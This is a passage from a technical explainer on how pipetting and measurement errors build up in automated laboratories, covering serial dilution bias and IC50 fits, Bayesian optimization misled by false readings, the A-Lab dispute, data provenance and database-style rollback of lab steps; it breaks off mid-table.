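Using fewer, larger dilution steps limits the build-up of error. Two 16-fold dilutions (10 microlitres into 150) cover the same range as eight twofold ones, and if every transfer is 10% short, the last well is 18% low instead of 35%. But small volumes are harder to pipette accurately. *Size Dependent Ternary Halide Solid Solutions in Perovskite Nanocrystals* (2026) gives the random error of the Opentrons OT-2 as ±0.6% at 300 microlitres, around ±2% at 50 and ±15% at 1.

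Random errors also introduce a slight bias. Garcia-Bonete, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Analysis of MicroScale Thermophoresis Data to Quantify Affinity of Protein:Protein Interactions*, describe a dilution series as a "biased random walk", in which more concentrations end up below the target than above it. They consider the effect negligible if volumes vary by less than 1%, and noticeable above 5%. In two of their simulated tests, the true binding constant was 5 micromolar and the analysis used a statistical method that tolerates outliers. Doubling the pipetting error widened the estimated range only from 3.4–5.6 to 3.2–6.4 micromolar. A constant bias is a bigger problem in such a series than random scatter.

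### What happens to the IC50

The software calculates the IC50, the midpoint of the dose-response curve, from the intended concentrations, the only ones it has. If only the first transfer is short, every well after A1 contains 5% less compound than labeled, and the fitted IC50 is almost 6% too high. A short sixth transfer would affect only the last three wells. For a compound with an IC50 of 5 micromolar, those wells are far below the midpoint, so the fitted IC50 would hardly change.

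If every transfer delivers 90 microlitres instead of 100, the true dilution factor is 2.11 instead of 2, and the actual concentration in each well is 100 × (intended/100)^1.078 micromolar. On the logarithmic axis of a dose-response plot, this changes only the horizontal scale of the curve, so the slope is 8% too steep and the midpoint is wrong by an amount that depends on the compound.

| True IC50 (micromolar) | Fitted IC50 | Error |
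|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.6 | 5% too high |
| 5 | 6.2 | 24% too high |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 47% too high |

The error affects potent compounds most because they reach their midpoint after more transfers. The ranking stays the same here, but a hundredfold difference in potency appears as about 72-fold.

Diluting too little at each step makes compounds look more potent than they are. Delley and colleagues measured a dilution of roughly 1.45-fold per step before their repair. At that rate, a compound with a true IC50 of 5 micromolar would reach its midpoint only around the eighth step, and the software would report an IC50 of 0.37 micromolar, about 13 times too potent.

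The error can also spread to other plates if the dilution series serves as a calibration standard. *Realizing the value in "non-standard" parts of the qPCR standard curve* discusses this for qPCR, which measures how much of a DNA sequence a sample contains. Laboratories dilute a known standard step by step and use the resulting curve to measure unknown samples, so a systematic dilution error grows with each step. If a standard is 35% less concentrated than its label states, a sample that gives the same signal gets a value 54% too high, even if that sample was prepared carefully.

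### Why the data can look fine

An 8% steeper slope would not alarm anyone, and the fit would be as tight as before. The usual quality score might not help either. Many laboratories judge a plate by its Z-factor, which in its common form compares two sets of control wells, one uninhibited and one fully inhibited:

*Z* = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂)/|μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean readings of the two sets, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. If the uninhibited wells read 1.00 ± 0.03 and the inhibited ones 0.10 ± 0.02, *Z* is 0.83, which most laboratories would consider very good. The formula doesn't use the dilution wells, so *Z* stays at 0.83 even if the last well is 35% low.

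In *Effect of liquid-handling accuracy on assay performance*, Hentz and Knaide (2013) deliberately made small changes to the volume of each component in two assays, one for binding to the protein streptavidin and one for the enzyme α-galactosidase. The changes measurably affected the IC50 but not necessarily the Z-factor. Because they knew which volumes they had changed, their experiment is good evidence that an early error can change later measurements. Technology Networks' *Effect of Liquid Handling Quality Control on Biological Assay Performance* adds that many laboratories judge their liquid handling by precision alone, and so would miss a constant bias.

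Comparing replicates reveals only errors that they do not share. *Optimizing production of serially diluted compounds and distribution to multiple targets* (Harris and Schweiker, 2001) describes a robotic system at Glaxo Wellcome that diluted each compound once and then distributed the series to several replicate plates. It could produce more than 200 plates in a working day. In such a design, a bad dilution goes into every replicate, so the replicates agree with one another despite the error.

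The layout of a single plate can cause the same problem. In the experiments behind *A Bayesian Model of Dose-Response for Cancer Drug Studies* (2019), a multi-headed pipette added cells one column at a time, and all the replicates of a drug dose sat in the same column. If a column received too few cells, the dose appeared to have killed some cells in every replicate. The paper concludes that separating the drug's effect from the pipetting error requires further assumptions. Spreading each dose over several columns would make the two easier to tell apart.

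The dye experiment by Delley and colleagues contained both kinds of error. They ran each dye in duplicate, once from a trough and once from a tube. The blocked tips affected some channels more than others, so the duplicates disagreed. The settled dye made every row too concentrated, which duplicates alone could not have exposed. This error became visible because the agent could check the readings against the expected halving at each step.

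Fully independent repeats are hard to find even in the published literature. *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data* searched ChEMBL, a public database of compound measurements, for series of at least ten compounds that two independent assays had tested on the same protein. It found twelve candidates, but in eleven of them the two assays had authors in common, and the twelfth was in the database by mistake.

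### Serial against direct dilution

One way to stop errors from accumulating is to prepare each well separately instead of from the one before. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* compares serial and direct dilution. In the serial version, the robot halved the concentration from column to column. In the direct version, it filled every well from two reservoirs, one with the dissolved substance and one with plain solvent.

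Even with food colouring in water, the robot's serial dilutions gave readings that jumped from one column to the next, in a pattern consistent with transfers that were too large. Plates made by hand had similar errors. The real target was lycopene, a red pigment, in the solvent DMSO, a mixture that colleagues compared to tomato puree at high concentrations. The robot did clearly worse than the person with this mixture. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* suggests that experienced people adjust to how a liquid behaves, while the robot used the same settings for every column. The team abandoned serial dilution for this work and warned that, if others confirm the result, the method is suitable only for coarse assays.

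Direct transfer kept an error in one well from affecting neighbouring wells, but lycopene was still hard to pipette. On a scale where the undiluted mixture is 1, the typical deviation from the intended dilution was 0.013 for food colouring in DMSO, 0.026 for a weak lycopene mixture and about four times that for a strong one. These figures come from comparing each well with the plate's overall trend, so they can't reveal a steady bias. The team acknowledges that a constant 5% error in volume would go undetected.

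The running example would be difficult to set up this way. A 100-microlitre well at 0.39 micromolar needs only 0.39 microlitres of the 100-micromolar stock, which is below the OT-2's minimum of 1 microlitre. The handler could first prepare an intermediate stock at 5 micromolar and use 7.8 microlitres of that, but any error in the intermediate stock would then affect every well made from it.

### Pipette tips and sound waves

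Acoustic dispensers can place much smaller volumes, so a laboratory can make each concentration directly from the stock. According to Chemistry World, the dispensers use intense sound waves to throw droplets upwards into an inverted plate without touching the liquid.

*Dispensing Processes Impact Apparent Biological Activity* (Ekins, Olechno and Williams, 2013) examined 14 compounds that inhibit EphB4, an enzyme involved in blood-vessel growth. AstraZeneca patents listed IC50 values for each compound with both dispensing methods. All 14 appeared more potent with acoustic dispensing, by factors from 1.5 to 276.5. The two sets of values correlated only weakly (R² = 0.25), and a compound's rank in one set did not reliably predict its rank in the other.

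The effect carried over to the next stage of the work, when Ekins and colleagues used each data set to build a pharmacophore, a map of the features a molecule needs in order to bind. The pharmacophore from the acoustic data had two hydrophobic (water-avoiding) features, and crystal structures of the enzyme with bound inhibitors also support a role for such features. The pharmacophore from the tip-based data had no hydrophobic features. Chemists relying on the tip-based values could have spent months improving the wrong part of the molecule.

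The comparison has weaknesses. The patents compared serial dilution with tips to direct dilution with sound, so both the dilution method and the dispensing method changed. The comparison also covered only fourteen compounds, and Olechno worked for Labcyte, which made the acoustic dispenser. However, other comparisons that Ekins and colleagues collected also found large differences. Among 1,090 compounds, 24% had IC50 values more than three times weaker with tips, and another 8% gave no value with tips. In a screen of 10,000 compounds at a single concentration, false positives made up 55% of the hits with tips and 19% with acoustic transfer. But in a test of four compounds that block a serotonin receptor, three looked less active with acoustic dispensing.

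Hanson, Ekins and Chodera (2015), in *Modeling error in experimental assays using the bootstrap principle*, used simulation to look for the cause of the discrepancy between the dispensing methods. They added plausible pipetting errors to a virtual experiment, carried them through to the result, and repeated this many times to see how the results spread and shifted. They found that making a dilution series can greatly amplify imprecision and add considerable bias. They write that this simple model helps explain a large amount of the discrepancy.

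Transfer error that builds up across a dilution series probably does not explain the most extreme cases. In the running example, the last well would be 256 times too dilute only if every transfer delivered about 33 microlitres instead of 100, which a laboratory would notice. For a compound whose potency differs 276-fold, the tips or the plastic are more likely to have interfered with the compound itself. Ekins and colleagues cite earlier reports that chemicals leaching from plastic tips can disturb an assay.

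### When the volume is right and the result is wrong

Compounds can also stick to plastic. *Automated Acoustic Dispensing for the Serial Dilution of Peptide Agonists* (2016) warns that peptides (short chains of amino acids) do this during serial dilution with tips, and that the loss can significantly change their measured potency. If 10% of the compound sticks at each transfer, the full volume of liquid still arrives, so pressure sensors and balances would not detect the loss. Each well is then 10% too dilute relative to the one before. After eight steps, the concentration in the last well is 57% too low, compared with 35% if each transfer were instead 10% short in volume.

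Carry-over, in which a little liquid ends up in the wrong well, causes the largest relative errors in the most dilute wells. A stray microlitre from A1 raises the concentration in A2 by about 1%, but it makes the last well about three and a half times too concentrated. In the control well, the same microlitre would affect the results for the whole row. With an IC50 of 5 micromolar, the contaminated control would show only 83% of the enzyme's full activity. If the software treats that as 100%, a well with half the full activity appears to have 60%, and the apparent IC50 rises to about 7 micromolar.

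Evaporation makes the remaining solution more concentrated. The 24-well plate in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* lost 1.6 to 1.8 milligrams of water per minute, or roughly 100 milligrams in an hour. If a well in the running example lost 10 of its 100 microlitres, its concentration would rise by 11%. A plate reader can fail to detect this because it measures through the liquid from above or below. The dye is more concentrated, but the light passes through 10% less liquid, so the absorbance hardly changes.

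A pause can distort a result without changing any volume. Suppose the handler adds enzyme to the first five wells and then stops for ten minutes while someone clears an error. By the time the reader measures the plate, those wells have reacted for 30 minutes and the others for 20. If colour forms at a steady rate, the first five are 50% darker than they should be relative to the rest. These wells contain the most compound, so it looks weaker than it is. Recording the time of each addition and measuring the rate of colour change, instead of taking a single reading, would largely correct this.

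Stock solutions also degrade with age. The lycopene team refrigerated its mixtures in the dark, but those two weeks or older had lost the three peaks that normally identify the pigment. Diluting such a stock would give the wrong calibration curve even if the pipetting were perfect.

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems of this kind in a self-driving laboratory that the team built at Argonne National Laboratory for battery liquids that must be kept away from air. Air leaked through pierced vial caps and thin plate seals. One solvent turned a polystyrene plate black almost immediately. Condensation on the inside of the seal bent the light and distorted the spectra unpredictably until the team shook the plates between readings and chose a different well shape.

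If the plates for two compounds are swapped before they reach the plate reader, the chemistry is unaffected. Both curves are smooth and both IC50 values may be correct, but each is assigned to the other compound. Reading the plates again in the same order repeats the error. One simple safeguard is to leave a different well blank on each plate, so that the position of the blank shows which plate the data came from.

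### Where to check

A check is often most useful just before one sample is split into many. Measuring the stock's concentration once can catch an error before it affects every row made from that stock, and checking a master plate can catch one before it is copied. Within the dilution, the first transfer deserves the most attention because eight wells depend on it, compared with one for the last transfer.

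A second natural place for a check is before a step that uses something scarce or destroys the sample. *Dilution with Digital Microfluidic Biochips* (2019), on devices that mix and split tiny droplets, describes earlier systems that checked for errors only at the end of the procedure. If they found one, they repeated all the mixing and splitting, which used more reagents, samples and time. In the running example, the check belongs before the enzyme is added. If 3% of rows are bad, the check catches 90% of them, and continuing with a bad row wastes $200, then the check saves an average of $5.40 per row. It is worth doing if it costs less than that, including the cost of false alarms.

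Adding dye to the compound stock, as described earlier, makes such a check possible and can help identify the fault. If only the first transfer was 10 microlitres short, A1 keeps 110 microlitres and A2 ends with 90. The reading depends on the total dye in the well, so A1 reads 10% high, A2 about 15% low and the next wells 5% low. If every transfer was 10 microlitres short, A2 reads 5% low, A3 reads 10% low, and the error continues to grow in later wells.

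For other workflows, the size of each step's error is a poor guide on its own. Independent errors combine as

(total error)² = (*s*₁σ₁)² + (*s*₂σ₂)² + …

where σ is the relative error of a step and *s* is how strongly the result depends on it. *Error Propagation Analysis for Quantitative Intracellular Metabolomics* lists random errors from 0.78% to 19.05% for the quantities in one procedure for measuring chemicals inside cells. The 19% belongs to the liquid left behind after separating the cells, and it matters only as much as that leftover liquid affects the answer. When one term dominates, improving the others is wasted effort. With contributions of 5%, 2% and 1%, the total is 5.5%. Removing the smallest altogether brings it to 5.4%, while halving the largest brings it to 3.4%.

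Measuring two properties of the same well can also help show whether pipetting caused a variation. In a test for *Size Dependent Ternary Halide Solid Solutions in Perovskite Nanocrystals*, an OT-2 put 50 microlitres of light-emitting particles into 94 wells. The emitted light varied by up to 4% and the absorption by up to 9%. If pipetting had caused the variation, wells with more particles should have both emitted and absorbed more light. The paper found no such relationship and attributes the larger spread to the absorption measurement.

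The handler can check for a consistent pipetting bias by reaching the same concentration in two ways. Four twofold dilutions and one 16-fold dilution should both give 6.25 micromolar. If every transfer is 10% short, the first method gives 5.0 micromolar and the second gives 5.7, which a good plate reader can tell apart. The comparison assumes that the percentage error is the same at small and large volumes, which a laboratory would have to confirm by weighing.

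The broadest check is a reference compound with a known IC50, which the same liquid handler dilutes on every plate and which goes through every later step. Its potency has to be similar to that of the compounds under test. If every transfer were 10% short, the measured value for a reference with an IC50 of 50 micromolar would shift by only 5%, and most laboratories would accept the plate, even though the value for a compound with an IC50 of 0.5 micromolar would be wrong by 47%. The reference also needs a separately prepared stock.

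Controls that go through the whole workflow can also catch faults that nobody thought to look for. In an early plate experiment at Argonne, the control wells slowly lost their colour from the top down. Robertson and colleagues concluded that air was getting through the sealing film and moved the measurements to a plate reader inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox.

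## How does a bad result mislead the choice of the next experiment?

In a self-driving laboratory, a result goes straight to the software that chooses the next experiment. A wrong result can therefore affect experiments that share no liquid, plate or instrument with the faulty one.

### How the loop chooses

Most of these laboratories choose the next experiment with Bayesian optimization. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely adopted method. Its statistical model, the surrogate, fits the past results and predicts the outcome at every untried condition, with an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The laboratory runs the condition with the highest score, adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again.

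The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. A high result raises the predictions around it, a low one lowers them, and the effect fades with distance. One common acquisition function is

score = predicted result + κ × uncertainty

where a larger κ favours regions that the laboratory knows little about.

ScatterLab, the gold-nanoparticle system described earlier, worked roughly this way. It ran 24 recipes with random settings and then let the optimizer choose the settings. According to Anker and colleagues, by experiment 28 the guided search had produced a better result than any of the random recipes. The team stopped that search at experiment 47, after six runs without improvement.

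### A false zero

Suppose a laboratory is looking for the reaction temperature that gives the highest yield, and can test seven temperatures from 40 to 100 °C in steps of 10. The true yield rises from 25% at 40 °C to 75% at 70 °C, then falls to 20% at 100 °C. The laboratory has already measured yields of 45% at 50 °C and 40% at 90 °C. In the run at 70 °C, the liquid handler drew air instead of a reagent, so no product formed and the software recorded a yield of zero.

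The table gives each temperature's score for three ways of recording the 70 °C run. The surrogate starts from an expected yield of 40% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It assumes a correlation of 0.61 between yields at temperatures 10 °C apart and measurement noise of 4 percentage points, and uses κ = 2.

| Temperature | Score if the run had worked (75%) | Score with the false zero | Score with "no valid result" |
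|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 73 | **78** | 75 |
| 50 °C | 53 | 52 | 53 |
| 60 °C | **85** | 46 | 75 |
| 70 °C | 81 | 9 | **80** |
| 80 °C | 82 | 43 | 72 |
| 90 °C | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 100 °C | 70 | 75 | 72 |

With the correct result, the software chooses 60 °C for the next run, close to the best temperature. With the false zero, it chooses 40 °C and then 100 °C, because the zero also lowers its predictions for 60 and 80 °C. If the laboratory can do only five runs, it then reports 50 °C as the best temperature, with a yield of 45%. The data don't look odd, because many reactions do fail in the middle of a range. If the result is recorded as "no valid result" instead of zero, the software tries 70 °C again.

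### A false peak

Now suppose the 70 °C run worked, but the instrument reported 85% at 90 °C instead of 40%. The next run is at 80 °C, which would have been a reasonable choice anyway, and gives 60%. The following run, at 100 °C, gives 20%. Neither result supports the high reading, but the surrogate still predicts 79% at 90 °C because it treats the reading as accurate to within a few points. After a run at 60 °C, the software returns to 90 °C. Three of the four runs since the false reading have been at 90 °C or a neighbouring temperature.

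The repeat gives 40%, and an ordinary surrogate model then predicts a value about halfway between the two results. If the campaign had ended one run earlier, the laboratory would have reported 90 °C as its best temperature.

If the search lasts long enough, an agent tends to discover that a high result was false, because it runs more experiments under similar conditions. After a false zero, the agent avoids similar conditions and may never discover the error.

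### Recording "failed" and "low" separately

A yield of zero can mean that the reaction doesn't work at that temperature, or that the laboratory never carried it out. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) draw this distinction in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*. If a condition fails to form the target material, the optimizer should learn from the failure, or it may keep proposing similar conditions. If the measurement, analysis or equipment failed, the missing value gives little information about the material, and the laboratory may need to measure again.

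In ScatterLab, operators could withhold faulty runs from the optimizer, but runs that formed no nanoparticles stayed in the data as valid poor results. These runs scored about 0.2 on a scale where lower is better.

Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) proposed floor padding in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*. When conditions fail to form the material, this method records the run as the worst valid result so far. A fixed penalty also works, but someone has to choose its value. The team compared the options on two artificial functions, with 100 observations per search and five searches per method. A penalty of 0 gave quick early progress on one function but did poorly on the other, while a penalty of −1 did the reverse. Floor padding gave quick early progress on both, although the −1 penalty reached a better final result on the first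 function.

The team then used floor padding to grow thin films of strontium ruthenate, a metallic oxide, while varying three growth settings. One of the five random starting conditions formed no strontium ruthenate, so the software gave it the worst quality score so far, 13.1. Within 35 growth runs the score reached 80.1, the highest reported for films of this material under tensile strain. The team did not run a parallel campaign with another method, so the results show that floor padding is practical but not how much it contributed.

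Floor padding would only reduce the effect of the false zero. The software would record 40% at 70 °C, and the next run would still be at 40 °C. However, 60 °C would keep a score of 67 instead of 46 and would be used for the sixth run.

### Learning where experiments work

Software can also model failure separately, using a second statistical model, a classifier, to estimate from past successes and failures how likely each condition is to work. It can then multiply the acquisition function's score by that probability or exclude conditions whose probability is below a threshold.

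*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 strategies in simulation, with 100 searches for each. The table shows four of them on three kinds of problem: mathematical functions with forbidden regions, a search for a stable solar-cell material among 1,276 candidates, and a search for the most potent of 270 possible drug molecules. The candidate counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

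| What the software does with failures | Share of runs that failed, four functions | Average rank on the functions (1 is best, 11 worst) | Solar-cell candidates tested (failures) | Drug molecules tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 28–56% | 8.2–9.2 | 174 (156) | 136 |
| Ignores them | 63–94% | 6.6–9.7 | 114 (99) | 21 |
| Records the worst value so far | 3–9% | 5.9–7.5 | 54 (43) | 32 |
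| Requires a 50% predicted chance of success | 9–50% | 4.1–5.0 | 52 (39) | 29 |

Ignoring failures did badly on the functions because a failed run didn't change the surrogate, so the software proposed the same condition again. This could also happen in the temperature example if 70 °C failed every time, perhaps because the product clogged the tubing. Runs recorded as "no valid result" therefore need a limit on retries. In the drug search, however, the software never tested the same molecule twice, and ignoring failures was the fastest of the four strategies.

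Floor padding avoided failures best on the functions, but it often searched less efficiently. Its penalty spreads to neighbouring conditions, which can include the best one. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that in all the real-world benchmark problems it analysed, the best design lay on the boundary between designs that work and designs that don't.

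The classifier's advantage in the solar-cell search is smaller than Hickman and colleagues suggest. They write that it avoided about 180 failed experiments compared with ignoring failures, but their percentages imply that it avoided about 60 per search, and only about four compared with floor padding. The figure of 180 seems to come from applying a 14% reduction to all 1,276 candidates, although a typical search tested far fewer.

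In these simulations, each condition either always works or always fails, and the measurements contain no noise. In a real laboratory, a blocked tip or dropped vial can make a run fail under a condition that otherwise works. A classifier trained to treat the air-filled transfer as a failure would learn that 70 °C is a bad temperature, repeating the original mistake. The laboratory first has to find out why the run failed, using the sensors and controls described earlier.

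### Outliers and repeats

A surrogate can also give less weight to readings that look wrong. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, prove that a single bad value, if extreme enough, can move an ordinary surrogate's predictions arbitrarily far from the truth. Their method gives full weight to any reading within a threshold *L* of an expected value. Beyond *L*, the weight falls as the difference grows, so even an infinitely wrong reading has limited influence.

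They prove that the search still converges on the best condition if the number of bad readings grows no faster than the fourth root of the number of runs. Ignoring a constant factor, that allows about three bad readings in 100 runs, or ten in 10,000. When the data contain no outliers, the guarantee is the same as for the ordinary method.

In a laboratory, however, a discovery can look like an outlier. In the temperature example, the expected yield is 40%. The true result at 70 °C differs from it by 35 percentage points and the false one at 90 °C by 45, so a threshold high enough to give the true result full weight will barely reduce the weight of the false one. The method works better for values far outside the plausible range, such as those caused by a saturated detector or a misplaced decimal point.

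Repeating a measurement doesn't depend on such a threshold. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that repeats can be used to estimate the noise, check reproducibility or confirm an apparent optimum, but they report no measured gain from repeating. Running everything twice halves the number of conditions a laboratory can test, while repeating only the results that would redirect the search takes far fewer runs. In the false-peak example, an immediate repeat at 90 °C would have given 40%, and a third run would have shown which value to discard. ScatterLab's team repeated its best recipe for the first target and obtained consistent scattering patterns.

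Surprisingly low results are also worth repeating, although an agent searching for the maximum has little reason to return to them. A repeat has to start early enough in the procedure to avoid carrying over the suspected fault.

Measurements partway through a run can show which results need this attention. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) found that optimizers given intermediate measurements usually reached good solutions sooner than those given only the final result. The paper did not study fault detection, but the same measurements could also be used for that.

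### The A-Lab dispute

All the remedies so far assume that the software has interpreted its measurements correctly. The best-known dispute over a self-driving laboratory is about how its software interpreted measurements.

The A-Lab in Berkeley makes inorganic powders. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 compounds from 58 targets. It called the compounds novel, and its original title ended in "novel materials".

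The team had no measured diffraction patterns for the targets, so it simulated patterns from computed crystal structures. Two machine-learning models estimated which compounds each product contained and in what proportions. Automated Rietveld refinement then checked the identification by adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fit the measured one.

If the resulting estimate put the target at more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted a success and stopped working on that target. Otherwise, once the recipes based on the literature had run out, an algorithm proposed new ones. The A-Lab also built up a list of 88 reactions between pairs of compounds, which it used to skip recipes whose outcome it could already infer. A misidentified product could therefore end a search too early or rule out an untested recipe.

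In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) praised the A-Lab's robotics and choice of recipes but concluded that it had made no new materials. They examined 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab team had obtained with human help. They believed that the software had misidentified most of the compounds and that the rest were already known.

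Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerns disorder, where two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random instead of each having its own. The database behind the A-Lab's targets contains only ordered structures, while the known version of a material is often disordered. Ordering can add peaks to the X-ray pattern or change peak heights, but X-rays may not reveal any difference if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They also criticised the test itself, because it looked for evidence of the target without properly ruling out known compounds or mixtures of them.

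Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023 with additional data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new data supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. That alone can't settle whether the A-Lab made the compounds, because a mixture of known compounds can have the same average composition as a new one.

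In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then analysed the diffraction patterns again by hand, and reviewers assessed the work. This reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

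The correction and the critique still disagree, partly because they use different standards. The A-Lab paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues ask whether the product differs from known materials. But Leeman and colleagues also found that known compounds explained some diffraction patterns better, while the corrected paper maintains that a satisfactory fit requires the target in all 36 cases.

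The robots carried out the recipes and produced samples and X-ray diffraction patterns good enough for other people to examine. The re-analysis supports the presence of the target in 36 cases, often alongside other products. The automated analysis didn't establish that any of the compounds was new to science or had its atoms ordered as predicted, and X-ray diffraction alone couldn't identify four of them.

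### Provenance

The re-analysis was possible because the team still had the original diffraction patterns and knew which sample each came from. A result's provenance is the record that links it to its samples, devices and processing steps.

ScatterLab stores its recipes, scattering patterns and optimizer results in one database. When the team switched from 5-nanometre to 10-nanometre particles, it recalculated the score of every earlier experiment from the stored patterns, so the second search could start with a trained surrogate model instead of new random runs. A laboratory that finds a mistake in its analysis software can recalculate its results the same way if it has kept the raw measurements and not just the scores.

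A physical fault needs a more detailed record. Suppose a technician discovers on Thursday that one of a liquid handler's eight channels is leaking. All eight passed a weighing test on Monday morning, so everything the leaking channel has dispensed since then is suspect. If the handler has filled 40 plates since Monday's test, with one dose-response curve per channel on each plate, 40 of the 320 curves are suspect. If the record lists only the handler and not the channel, all 320 are.

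The laboratory then follows the links forward from those wells.

| Item after the leak | Link to the fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A reading from a well that the channel filled | Direct | Withdraw it |
| A plate diluted from that well | Contains its liquid | Withdraw its readings too |
| An unknown sample measured against a standard from that well | Calculation | Recalculate it with a sound standard |
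| A surrogate fitted to the withdrawn readings | Calculation | Fit it again without them |
| A later experiment that the surrogate chose, run on another handler | Decision only | Keep the result |

The last row is easy to get wrong because an experiment chosen for a bad reason can still give a good measurement, and deleting that measurement would waste valid data. Telling a badly chosen experiment from a bad measurement requires a record of where the liquid went and which version of the data the software used for each choice.

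A laboratory that withdraws a reading should keep it on record but mark it so that no calculation uses it. The diagnosis may change, as the A-Lab's did, and the suspect readings may help to show when the leak began. The laboratory should choose which readings to withdraw by whether the fault affected them, because if it investigates only disappointing curves, it will remove false zeros but keep false peaks.

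Gradual drift has no clear starting point. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend storing the context of old data, such as the batch of starting material, the calibration and the analysis procedure. They also recommend repeating reference conditions to check whether old and new results still agree. Software can then give older data less weight or treat two periods as related but separate experiments. They add that systematic demonstrations of such methods in materials laboratories are still rare.

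Withdrawing a single bad value can redirect a search. In the false-zero example, the laboratory had run five temperatures and settled on 50 °C. Suppose it then finds the empty transfer in its records and withdraws the zero, but keeps the valid results at 40 and 100 °C. The score for 70 °C rises from 10 to 83, the highest of the seven, so the sixth run is at 70 °C, which the search had abandoned.

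## When can a laboratory step be undone?

Rollback restores an earlier state exactly, while compensation makes up for an earlier action with a new one, without restoring the earlier state. Software can quickly withdraw a false reading without changing the rest of the data. But if a liquid handler puts 100 microlitres into the wrong well, no command can remove the liquid and leave both wells as they were. Most wet steps allow compensation at best, and often only for a short time.

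### What a database can undo

The theory of undoing comes from databases. Suppose a bank moves $100 between two accounts. The program subtracts 100 from one record and then adds 100 to the other. If it crashed between the two steps, the money would disappear. A database therefore groups the two changes into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole (commits) or has no effect (aborts). Databases commonly do this by writing the old and new values to a log. If the program crashes halfway, the database works backwards through the log and restores the old values.

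*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes which actions a database can undo from its log. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need to be undone. "Protected" actions, such as updating an account, can and must be undone if the transaction aborts. "Real" actions, such as handing out cash or moving part of an aircraft's wing, cannot be undone.

His remedy was to postpone real actions. The database keeps a list of them and carries them out only when the transaction commits, so an aborted withdrawal never releases any cash. This works because nothing else in the transaction needs the banknotes. In the dilution, the second transfer needs the liquid from the first, so the orchestrator can't hold back all eight transfers until they are certain to succeed. It can still postpone some steps, for example by leaving the enzyme in the freezer until a dye reading shows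 that the row is good.

Gray still held this view 25 years later. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he pointed out that nobody can un-drill a hole in a piece of metal, and said the best option is a new transaction that reverses the effects of the old one as far as possible.

### Sagas and compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this option into a method. They wanted to break up long transactions, which tied up parts of a database and delayed shorter ones. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions that take effect one at a time, each paired with a compensating transaction. If the first three succeed and the fourth fails, the database runs the compensating transactions for the third, second and first, in that order. Similarly, when a customer cancels a trip, a travel agent cancels the car, the hotel and the flight, though the customer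 may still owe a fee.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) shows that compensation can guarantee an acceptable state, which may differ from the one that would exist if the original action had never happened. In its example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The shop can refund the money, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier, and the shop has to decide whether to cancel that too. A strict undo would also reverse every transaction that had used data from the sale, and every transaction that had used data from those transactions. Compensation tries to leave these later transactions in place.

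In the running example, suppose the first transfer delivers 120 microlitres instead of 100. Well A2 then holds 220 microlitres at 54.5 micromolar instead of 200 at 50. Adding 20 microlitres of buffer brings the concentration to 50 micromolar but raises the volume to 240 microlitres, so the handler has to mix the well and discard 40. Fresh stock can replace the 20 microlitres missing from A1. These steps repair the row without returning any liquid from A2 to A1.

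The repair works only before the second transfer. Once the handler has moved liquid from A2 to A3, A3 also contains too much compound, and diluting A2 doesn't correct A3. In Korth and colleagues' mathematics, this is a question of whether two operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Adding buffer to A2 and drawing liquid from it do not commute. After eight transfers, each well needs its own correction, so preparing a new row is simpler.

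Korth and colleagues also require a compensation to finish once it has started, which no laboratory can guarantee. The fault that spoiled the original transfer can also prevent the extra 20 microlitres of buffer from being delivered. Gray had allowed for such cases in software by letting the compensating transaction request human help if all else failed.

### Ten laboratory steps

The table classifies ten common steps. It describes ordinary materials, and the time limits are rough.

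| Step | What is possible | Reason | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a plate | Nothing to restore, in most cases | Light passes through the sample, though it can bleach some dyes | None for a stable sample |
| Moving an empty arm | Exact restoration | The arm has changed nothing but its own position | Until something enters its path |
| Changing a set point | Exact restoration of the setting | The sample may already have warmed or cooled | Seconds to minutes, before the sample responds |
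| Drawing liquid | Near-exact restoration, into the same well | A clean tip adds nothing, but a film of liquid stays behind | Until the tip drips or touches another liquid |
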